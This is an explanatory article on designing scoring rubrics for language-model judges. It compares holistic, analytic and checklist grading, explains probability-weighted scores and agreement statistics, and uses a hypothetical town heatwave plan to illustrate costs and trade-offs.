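# Designing scoring rubrics for language models that grade open-ended text

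## What a rubric is and how a language model uses one

A rubric is a written guide for grading work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a research proposal or an emergency plan. It lists the qualities that count and describes what better and worse work looks like. Examiners have graded with rubrics for about half a century. Since 2023, large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of this grading. The model receives a text and a rubric and returns a score or a verdict. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

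The score depends on both the model and the rubric, so *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the two together and treats one model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. In one of its examples, a rubric asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge with that rubric may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window, even though the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics, because the rubric doesn't require the judge to compare the reply with the policy.

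### An example: a town's heatwave plan

A hypothetical town of 40,000 people has asked for draft heatwave plans and wants an LLM judge to grade them. The council has already decided what a plan must contain, what the town can spend, and which facts the writers may rely on.

| What the council supplies | Content |
|---|---|
| Ten required points | The temperature that triggers the plan; an official in charge; public warnings; cooled public rooms; checks on old people living alone; transport to the cooled rooms; drinking water in public places; arrangements with care homes and the hospital; rules for schools and outdoor work; a review afterwards |
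| Fixed resources | €60,000 for the summer and eight staff, each working eight hours a day |
| Factual briefing | 1,200 residents over 75 live alone; a home visit takes 20 minutes including travel; three public buildings have air conditioning; opening one of them costs €900 a day |

One draft covers nine of the ten points and leaves out transport. It promises a daily visit to every resident over 75 who lives alone, which means 1,200 visits, but eight staff can make only 192. It also directs people to five cooled buildings when the briefing lists three. A grader has to turn the nearly complete coverage, the unworkable visiting plan and the basic factual error about the town into a score.

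### Criteria, score bands and ways of scoring

In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), an article for teachers, the education researcher James Popham defines a rubric as having evaluative criteria, quality definitions and a scoring strategy.

A criterion is one thing the grader assesses when using the rubric. The rubric for the heatwave plan needs at least three criteria: coverage (how many of the ten points does the text contain?), feasibility (could the town carry out the plan with its money and staff?) and consistency (does the plan contradict itself or the briefing?).

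Popham's quality definitions correspond to score bands. A score band is a score, or a range of scores, with a description of the work that earns it. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) reprints a judge prompt with five bands, numbered 0 to 4, for comparing an answer with a reference answer. An answer earns a 3 if it agrees with the reference apart from minor omissions, and a 2 if it is moderately relevant but contains inaccuracies. The description of a 2 is a mixed band because it combines two criteria, relevance and accuracy.

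The scoring strategy determines how many judgements the grader makes. In holistic grading, the grader weighs all the criteria together and gives one overall score. The draft above might get a 6, but a reader could not tell whether the missing transport or the impossible visits had lowered the score. In analytic grading, each criterion gets its own score, perhaps 9 for coverage and 2 for feasibility, and a stated rule combines them. Checklist grading breaks the criteria into narrower items, such as "the plan states the temperature that triggers it", and the grader marks each one as met or not met.

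Usage varies a little. Popham counted holistic scoring as a normal way to use a rubric. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) regard holistic scoring as a precursor of true rubrics. They also call checklist items "atomic".

The verdicts on separate criteria then have to be combined into a score. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), gives every criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The program adds up the weights of the criteria that the text meets, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose each of the ten required points weighs 1 and a contradiction with the briefing weighs −2. The draft, which meets nine of the points and contradicts the briefing, scores (9 − 2) / 10 = 0.7.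 A second penalty of −2 for exceeding the staff would lower the score to 0.5. The judge supplies only the verdicts, while whoever writes the rubric sets the weights and so decides how many required points an impossible promise should cancel out.

### A short history

The word "rubric" comes from the Latin *ruber*, red. In the 15th century a rubric was a section heading in a book, named for the large red letters with which monks began each major section. Popham dates the modern sense to about the 1970s, when specialists who scored students' compositions began to use the word for their scoring rules. Many early rubrics were written for large, high-stakes examinations, and they were long because detailed rules make two scorers more likely to agree.

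LLM judges arrived in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could pick the better of two chatbot answers. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to score news summaries on criteria such as coherence and relevance. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.514, against 0.474 for the best earlier method they tested. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures are out of date, but the basic set-up has changed much less.

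### What the judge receives and what it returns

An LLM judge receives a single block of text, the prompt, which normally contains a description of the task, the text to grade, the rubric, and an instruction about the format of the judge's reply. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used for grading a single answer is a minimal example. The model is instructed to act as an impartial judge and consider six factors, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It must first write a short explanation, then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can find. The prompt doesn't describe what a 6 or a 7 means. Popham's definition of a rubric requires a separate description for each level, so by that definition this is a rating scale and only part of a rubric.

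The prompt can also include material to check the text against. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some on problems it could solve when asked separately. With a reference answer in the prompt, it failed in only 3 of 20. The trial is tiny and the model is old, but even a newer judge cannot check that the town has three cooled buildings if it never receives the heatwave briefing.

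The model may return a bare number, a number with an explanation, or a set of verdicts. Autorubric makes a separate call to the model for each criterion, and each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a sentence or two of explanation. These explanations help a person audit the scores, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

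### How a score arises

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The judge generates its score in the same way. Suppose it is about to score a heatwave plan, and its probabilities are 10% for 6, 55% for 7 and 35% for 8. If the software always picks the most likely token, the plan gets a 7. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, the plan gets an 8 about one time in three, so the same judge can give the same plan different scores on different runs.

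A program can also use the whole distribution. Liu and colleagues multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results:

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

For the plan above, this gives 0.6 + 3.85 + 2.8 = 7.25. A rival plan with 35% on 6, 55% on 7 and 10% on 8 would get 6.75, although the most likely score for both is 7. Liu and colleagues introduced the method because their judges favoured one digit, often the 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and returned whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, which left many texts tied.

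The method also works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to scores from 0 to 100, where a judge that puts 60% probability on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34. The method assumes that each score is a single token. Some models split 85 into the tokens 8 and 5, so a program that looks only at the first token would record an 8.

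Some providers do not reveal the probabilities. OpenAI did not reveal them for GPT-4 in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and estimated each score's probability as the share of runs that gave that score.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four models on pairs of answers for which humans had already picked a winner. The probability-weighted average score identified the winner more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the benefit came from ties. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the average still identified the winner in 72% of those ties. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which graded companies' climate disclosures, likewise found that weighting by probability separated an "A-List"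 of companies from the rest more clearly.

The gain from averaging shrinks when the judge reasons before it scores. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an explanation written before the score influences it, and by the end of the explanation one score is usually much more likely than the others. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a brief explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores on that benchmark from 10% of the scale to 4%. Averaging raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.4% with the explanation and from 84.0% to 88.0% without it. The distribution can be very narrow even without an explanation. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) reports a model that put nearly 100% of the probability on a single answer, so the distribution was artificially flattened before averaging. Current models often reason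 at far greater length than these did, so averaging probably helps them less, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Three things a good score needs

A judge that gives every heatwave plan an 8 has perfect reliability, which is how consistent scores are when the same text is graded again. But it is useless because it has no discriminative power, which is how well scores separate better texts from worse ones, given the noise in the scores. Its agreement with humans, which is how closely its scores match those of human graders using the same standard, will still be fairly high if most of the plans happen to deserve an 8.

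Real judges show milder versions of this. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1000, three times each. One or two calls gave highly repeatable scores, and averaging more calls made them steadier but not more accurate. All 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed by up to 219 points in severity, a grader's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others. That gap can determine whether an essay passes, but correlation can't detect it, because the correlation stays the same when a grader takes 200 points off every essay. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that did not record who graded each essay, which may have lowered the correlations.

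A judge can also give repeatable scores yet fail to distinguish better texts from worse ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts either to leave the quality under test intact or to change it with a minimal edit. Judges that rarely reacted to the harmless edits scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to the edits that mattered. In the heatwave case, such a judge would rightly ignore a change of typeface but might also overlook a change from three cooled buildings to five.

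### The statistics

Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders choose the same label, corrected for chance. The correction matters because two graders who each toss a fair coin will agree half the time (*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If humans gave an 8 to 60 of 100 plans, a judge that always answers 8 agrees with them 60% of the time, but chance agreement is also 60%, so kappa is 0. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.

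Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and to numerical scores. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, a 2 and an 8 count as a larger disagreement than a 7 and an 8.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts, rather than from differences between graders or random noise. Like other reliability ratios, it rises when the texts differ more. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how strong this effect can be with a related coefficient for checklists. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. This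 is a serious problem for fixed thresholds. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sensibly recommends checking a judge's consistency before comparing it with humans, but it counts reliability above 0.7 as acceptable. Zhu objects that reliability partly depends on which texts the judge scored.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of texts that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ties distort it, and versions of tau handle them differently. In the *G-EVAL* experiments, GPT-4's whole-number scores had a higher tau than its probability-weighted scores (0.446 against 0.418), which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties rather than better grading.

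Macro F1 suits verdicts such as "met" and "not met". For each verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the verdict "met", precision is the fraction of items marked "met" that were actually met, and recall is the fraction of met items that the judge marked "met". Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the verdicts' F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. If 90% of checklist items are met, a judge that marks everything "met" is right 90% of the time but has a macro F1 of about 0.47.

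## Choosing between one overall score, separate scores and a checklist

An LLM judge could give the heatwave draft a single 6, or a 9 for coverage and a 2 for feasibility, or a dozen verdicts of "met" or "not met". Most recent advice favours splitting the grade into parts, but experiments only partly support this. In several of them, one overall score matched human graders better than a sum of the parts did, and it cost less. The results depended heavily on what the parts were and whether the judge graded them all in one call.

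### The case for each structure

Holistic grading needs no formula for combining scores, and the judge can weigh one fault more or less heavily because of another. For example, an impossible visiting scheme matters more in a plan that has no other way to reach people living alone. The drawback of a single score is that it doesn't show why the text received it or what needs fixing, and Chen and colleagues give this as the reason for the move towards separate criteria.

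In the Autorubric paper, Rao and Callison-Burch argue for analytic grading partly because scoring each criterion alone limits the halo effect, in which one impression influences other scores. Models that grade essays do show some halo effect, though Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that they show more than trained humans. Separate scores also let the rubric's author calculate kappa for each criterion and find the unreliable ones. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used separate scores for student answers in economics and medical education, with models scoring individual criteria and a program calculating the total. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human grader with a model did not lower agreement within the group. The models never gave an overall score directly, so the result can't show which structure is better.

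*Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, uses a checklist and scores each reply by the percentage of items it passes. The paper argues that a pass/fail verdict on one narrow point is easier to obtain than an overall score, which requires a strong judge because the judge must weigh many qualities at once.

These arguments are about how easy each judgement is. But a set of accurate verdicts can still add up to the wrong grade.

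### Agreement with human graders

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used texts that humans had already graded both as a whole and in parts. Some were school essays on three topics, with an overall score from one group of graders and scores on four or five criteria from another. The rest were 250 chatbot answers to instructions. Three experts had given each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each requirement.

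The judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both released in 2024. Huynh and colleagues took probability-weighted scores from them and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. These are the results for the chatbot answers, with no examples in the prompt:

| How the judge graded | GPT-4o against the same kind of human label | GPT-4o against human overall scores | Llama against the same kind of human label | Llama against human overall scores |
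|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Checklist, each item in its own call | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.445 | 0.421 |
| Checklist, all items in one call | 0.167 | 0.34 | 0.166 | 0.183 |

The columns headed "same kind of human label" compare the judge's overall scores with human overall scores, and its yes/no verdicts with human yes/no verdicts. The rows in these columns are hard to compare because yes/no labels produce many ties, which limit how high tau can go. If humans answered "yes" to 80% of the questions, a judge that ranked every met item above every unmet one would still reach a tau of only about 0.57. When all three rows are measured against human overall scores, the judge's overall score still has the highest tau and the single-call checklist the lowest, but for GPT-4o the gap is much smaller.

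Part of the checklist's lower agreement with the experts' overall scores comes from how its answers are combined. Even the experts' own checklist answers, converted to percentages, agreed with their overall scores at only 0.53 to 0.55, not far above the 0.474 for GPT-4o's checklist. A percentage counts every requirement equally, but Huynh and colleagues suggest that the experts gave some requirements more weight than others in their overall scores.

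The same problem arises with the essays, where Huynh and colleagues used a stricter rule. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. They chose this rule, called Pareto dominance, to avoid inventing weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Under it, a heatwave plan with 9 for coverage and 2 for feasibility can't be ranked against one with 8 and 9, although any council would prefer the second. On the first essay topic, GPT-4o's agreement with the human overall scores was 0.437 when it graded holistically and 0.279 when it graded each criterion in a separate call. On the other two topics, agreement fell by less, from 0.695 to 0.669 and from 0.629 to 0.585. The criteria also differed between the two sets of human scores. Under the overall rubric for the first topic, graders had to ignore spelling and grammar,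 while the separate criteria included writing conventions.

The complexity of the overall rubric also seems to matter. Huynh and colleagues define complexity as the number of criteria, how far the level descriptions depend on one another, and how much ambiguity the grader must resolve. On the first essay topic, which had the most complex overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with humans better on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score, even when it graded all five in one call. On the two topics with simpler rubrics, it agreed with humans better on the overall score than on most of the criteria. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on three essay topics.

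Examples had mixed effects. For GPT-4o, adding background information and three graded essays to the separate-call prompts raised agreement on all 13 essay criteria, in one case from 0.452 to 0.554. The same additions significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three criteria. For overall scores on the chatbot answers, three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant. The original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two topics and raised it on the third.

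All these effects are much smaller than the effect of human disagreement. GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 when all three experts had given a chatbot answer the same overall score, and 0.220 when all three had given different scores.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reports a larger advantage for holistic grading. The best open-weight model reached a weighted kappa of 0.601 on essays with one overall score, 0.414 on essays with three criteria and 0.321 on essays with six. But the three sets contain different essays, graded by different people on different scales, so the rubric structure may not explain the gap. Comparisons within each set are more informative. Adding a full description of every score level helped all five models when they gave one overall score. On the three-criterion essays, similar descriptions hurt all five, and a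 bare list of criterion names worked better. An analytic rubric gives the judge much more description to apply, and these models did not always use the extra text well.

### Where the parts come from

A list of criteria can come from an expert, from a model or from the text being graded, and the results differ sharply. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested several of these options. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

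- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the experts' rubric and returns one score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a grading procedure.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required element in a separate call, and a program adds up the verdicts.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program fits their weights to artificial examples.
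- **Prompt optimisation:** a tool called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

The texts were 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. They did not run every method on every dataset.

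The single rubric usually had the smallest error. With GPT-4o on the essays, it missed the expert score by 11.9% of the scale on average, against 15.5% for criteria decomposition and 33.3% for prompt optimisation. With GPT-4.1 on the replies to harmful requests, the errors were 9.8% for the single rubric, 23.5% for decomposition and 43.6% for metaprompting. Decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten combinations of model and dataset where it was tested.

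Dev and colleagues suggest that metaprompting added noisy detail, and that the two methods tuned on artificial examples overfit to those examples. The artificial texts probably did not resemble the real ones closely enough. Larger models could also handle several criteria in one prompt, so they had less to gain from splitting the criteria into separate prompts.

RAND's headline figure, a cut in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, provides little evidence about rubric structure because the gain comes from using a better model. The figure compares the single rubric on the tested models with a single rubric on two weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus (an older open model trained for grading). The evidence about structure comes from comparing methods on the same model.

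Those comparisons are evidence against criteria that a model generates from a general rubric, but they are more favorable to lists that experts wrote. Each biology question came with its own list of 1 to 22 required elements, and checking them one at a time reduced the error for all three smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. The error rose slightly for GPT-4.1 (from 12.0% to 14.4%) and GPT-4o (from 13.1% to 14.6%). With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On the DNA-ordering records, the list did worse for all five models. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. They would consider checking items separately for small models or long lists, after testing that approach against the single rubric.

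The direction of the check also matters. A judge can split the text it is grading into claims and verify each one, or split the reference material into points and look for each one in the text. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared both methods against a holistic rubric. In every version, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported" in a single call.

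On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings, all four judges were more accurate with the holistic rubric than when checking the candidate answer's claims, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points. The difference came from the partly supported answers, which Zhang had made by keeping only the first half of the points in the reference, so everything in them could be true. For instance, one reference covers both the passage and the ratification of the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, but the shortened answer gives only the date of ratification. A judge that lists the claims in that answer finds one, confirms it and calls the answer supported, because the missing claim is not on its list. When checking claims, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the partly supported answers, and Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, recognised 55.5%.

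The gap closed when the judge listed the reference's points and looked for each one in the candidate. Accuracy on ASQA rose to between 86.8% and 97.5%, 12.5 to 21.3 points above the holistic rubric. In a smaller test, telling the judge to consider completeness did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's work as evidence that fine-grained decomposition makes omissions harder to detect, but these results limit that conclusion to judges that decompose the candidate rather than the reference.

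The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where checking the candidate's claims beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3.25 points, a significant difference for two of the four judges. The wrong answers in that set are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, so a claim-by-claim check can catch them. On ASQA, checking both the candidate's claims and the reference's points in one call was more accurate than the holistic rubric but less accurate than checking the reference's points alone, and it used over 70% more tokens than the holistic rubric.

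The test was unusually tidy because the fully supported answers were word-for-word copies of the reference and the partly supported ones were mechanical cuts. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and was more lenient, accepting nine incomplete ASQA answers as supported because what they stated was correct. Against those labels, the ranking flipped. Checking the candidate's claims came first for every judge tested, by one or two answers, and checking the reference's points came last. Whichever structure they use, rubric writers still have to decide whether an omission is a fault.

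The council has made that decision by requiring ten points. To grade coverage, the judge should therefore check the plan for each point on the council's list. To grade consistency, it should compare each of the plan's claims, such as the five cooled buildings, with the briefing.

### One call or separate calls

A judge can grade all the criteria in one call or make a separate call for each. For the two models Huynh and colleagues tested, this choice mattered a great deal with checklists. When all the yes/no questions shared one call, both put far too much probability on "yes". In separate calls, their answers were distributed more like the humans' answers. Huynh and colleagues attribute the excess of "yes" to confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later answers.

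The effect was weaker and less consistent on the essays. Grading each criterion in a separate call gave higher agreement on 12 of 13 criteria for Llama but only 8 for GPT-4o, and no difference exceeded 0.06. When all the criteria were graded in one call, agreement on two topics fell from the first criterion to the third and then recovered. A criterion's place in the list might therefore matter, but the third criterion, language, also had the lowest agreement in separate calls, so it may be hard to grade wherever it appears.

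*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for cases where a judge's verdict on one item changes with the other items graded beside it. An ideal judge's verdict would depend only on the text and that item. The researchers, from Peking University and Tencent, tested for interference by comparing each item graded alone with the same item graded in the full list, comparing small lists with larger ones, shuffling the order, and adding irrelevant items from other tasks.

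The judges were four small open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, where the judge marks medical conversations against a checklist, the largest model gave the same verdict on 88.7% of items whether it judged them one at a time or as a full list. All verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation does not explain the changes, since each model gave the same result at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation.

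The 36% is low mainly because it counts only cases where all eight verdicts stay the same. If each verdict has an 88% chance of staying the same, all eight will do so only about 36% of the time. Agreement per item barely changed as this met/unmet checklist grew from two items to eight. With graded scores, however, the difference per item did grow. On ResearchQA, which scores answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each item, the average difference between the two ways of grading rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. In one example from a third dataset, grading three criteria together raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered the factuality score from 3 to 2.

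Some of these shifts cancel out in the total. On ResearchQA, total scores from the two ways of grading correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, so the choice between them may matter little to a user who only wants to rank answers. The correlation was lower, 0.77 to 0.85, on the dataset with only three criteria. The choice matters more to a user who wants to tell a writer which points are missing, because that feedback depends on the individual verdicts.

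The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains the judge to grade a full list of items as it would grade each item alone. The judge first grades the full list, and a program splits its output into one passage per item. A slowly updated copy of the same model then processes each passage with only that item from the list in its prompt. Training moves the judge's token probabilities towards the copy's. For the smallest Qwen model on ResearchQA, the share of answers with all verdicts unchanged rose from 22% to 59%. For the largest model on HealthBench, it stayed at 36%. The method requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. Its gains were also much smaller for a model that reasoned at length before answering.

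SARA also assumes that the verdict to keep is the one a judge gives when it grades an item separately. On HealthBench, the smallest Qwen model agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of items when it graded the whole list in one call and on 72.9% when it graded each item separately. After training, its one-call agreement fell to 73.1%. The other items in a list can evidently give a judge useful context.

Newer judges seem to lose little accuracy when they grade all criteria at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using about 5,000 pairs of text and criterion from nine sets of human-graded texts. Each judge graded every text twice, once with all criteria in one call and once with a call for each, and gave a separate verdict on every criterion both times.

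Of the 27 comparisons of accuracy, 16 showed the two modes to be equivalent within 5 percentage points and 7 were inconclusive. In the remaining four, one call was about 6 points more accurate for two judges on essays by learners of English, and 4.5 to 5.3 points less accurate for one judge on each of two other sets. All six comparisons on checklists of met/unmet items showed equivalence. These results differ greatly from the drop to 0.167 in the GPT-4o experiment. The difference may be because the 2026 judges reason before answering and write an explanation for each verdict, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

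Equal average accuracy doesn't prove that interference has gone, because verdicts can change in both directions and leave the average the same. On the English learners' essays, grading everything together raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13.2% to 30.6% but lowered its accuracy on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%. Someone who relies on individual verdicts should grade a sample of texts both ways and compare the verdicts item by item.

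### What each option costs

The nine sets contain 1,021 texts with an average of 4.9 criteria each. Dividing the bills that Rao and Callison-Burch report by the number of texts gives these costs:

| Judge | All criteria in one call, per 1,000 texts | One call per criterion, per 1,000 texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.99 | $1.80 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.28 | $20.17 | 1.79 |
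| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.33 | $4.09 | 1.23 |

Nearly five times as many calls cost less than twice as much. The judge's output accounts for most of the cost, and the judge has to reason about each criterion and explain each verdict whether it grades the criteria together or separately. Providers also charge less for instructions repeated across calls.

The ratio would be higher for long documents, because the texts in these sets were short. Grading a 6,000-token heatwave plan (roughly 4,500 words) on twelve items in separate calls means sending 72,000 tokens of plan text, instead of 6,000 in a single call. At Luna's standard input price of $0.20 per million tokens, that costs $14.40 per 1,000 plans instead of $1.20, excluding the rubric and output. Putting the plan before the criterion in the prompt should reduce the difference, since the provider could then reuse the plan across calls.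 Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion first, so they paid the full input price for the text on almost every Luna call.

An overall score normally uses fewer tokens because the judge writes less. In Zhang's ASQA test, the holistic rubric used 410 to 507 tokens per answer, and checking answers for the reference's points used 28% to 29% more. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with long lists of answers, the same check used 63% to 69% more tokens but barely improved accuracy, because the holistic rubric was right more than 99% of the time.

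### When to use each structure

One overall score is the better choice when the user wants a ranking or a rough level, the judge is a strong model, and the rubric has a few criteria that are easy to weigh together. It also suits cases where the only human grades available for comparison are overall ones. It takes little work to add as a baseline for a more elaborate structure, and the RAND and ASQA results show that elaborate methods can fail to beat it.

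Separate scores are worth the extra work when a text, like the heatwave draft, can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and the reader needs to know which. They also make sense when the description of each overall level has become so complicated that it combines several requirements. Combining the scores then requires a rule that the rubric's author can defend. If nobody can say how much coverage should make up for poor feasibility, it is better to report the scores side by side than to add them up.

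A checklist works best when experts can name the required points in advance. It helps small models more than large ones, and it gives a writer the most specific feedback. The items should come from the requirements rather than from the text under review, and important items should have more weight. An older or smaller judge should grade each item in a separate call. For a current judge, grading all the items in one call is a reasonable default if a sample graded both ways shows few changed verdicts.

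The council could also combine these structures, using one call to check the ten required points, another to score feasibility and a third to compare the plan's claims with the briefing. That would send each 6,000-token plan three times instead of twelve. None of these experiments tested such a combination, so the council would need to compare it with a single overall score on plans that people have already graded.

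## Choosing the number of score levels and the number range

Whichever structure the council picks, it must also decide which answers the judge may give. For a required point, these could be "met" and "not met", with or without "partly met". A feasibility score could run from 1 to 5, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. It is easy to confuse how many levels of quality the judge can tell apart with whether the numerals themselves affect its scores. If they do, a plan given 4 out of 5 might not get 80 out of 100. Switching from 0–5 to 0–100 usually changes both the number of levels and the numerals, which makes many experiments on scales hard to interpret.

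### Two verdicts or three

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for using only two score levels. Their benchmark tests "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports, on 101 requests that range from business plans to historical analysis. People wrote all 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per request, without help from a model. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes.

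The weights run from −5 to 5, and a weight of 4 or 5 marks an essential criterion. The judge rates each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. As in Autorubric, the score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a heatwave plan partially satisfies a criterion weighted 5, fully satisfies one weighted 2, and partially commits a fault weighted −4. It scores (2.5 + 2 − 2) / 7 = 0.36.

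Nine people graded 303 reports from three agents, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same reports. The models' macro F1 against the human verdicts was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts, but between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without improving discriminative power.

The numbers support a much weaker conclusion, because the judges never had to choose between two verdicts. Sharma and colleagues took the three-level verdicts and counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which automatically removes some disagreements. If the judge's verdict is "partially" and the human's is "not", the two disagree before the merger and agree after it, while verdicts that already agreed still agree. The merger also changes what the score means, because it removes both half marks for good points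 and half penalties for faults. The plan above would then score 2/7, or 0.29.

Guessing is also easier with two verdicts. If the verdicts are equally common, random guesses give a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. The judges averaged 0.73 and 0.55, beating guessing by similar margins of 0.23 and 0.21. Those margins are 46% of the possible improvement over guessing with two verdicts and 32% with three. These baselines are rough because the real verdicts were probably not equally common. "Partially satisfied" seems to have been fairly rare, since the drop in the agents' scores after the merger implies that it covered roughly 12% to 16% of the weight, leaving penalties aside. Macro F1 counts all verdicts equally, so this rare and awkward verdict determined a third of the three-level figure.

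The claim about discriminative power has even less support. The three agents ranked in the same order with half marks (0.677, 0.664 and 0.566) and without them (0.615, 0.597 and 0.487). But these scores are averages over 101 requests, so we can't tell from them whether half marks help distinguish one report from another.

Two verdicts are still a sensible choice for a checklist, because the number of items provides the resolution. Ten items marked "met" or "not met" allow eleven different totals. A single two-level verdict on feasibility, however, would give the same mark to a plan that overspends by €500 and to the draft with the impossible visiting scheme.

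### Five levels or more

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, graded students' short answers to science questions with two, three and five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the drop in kappa isn't explained by two labels being easier to guess than five.

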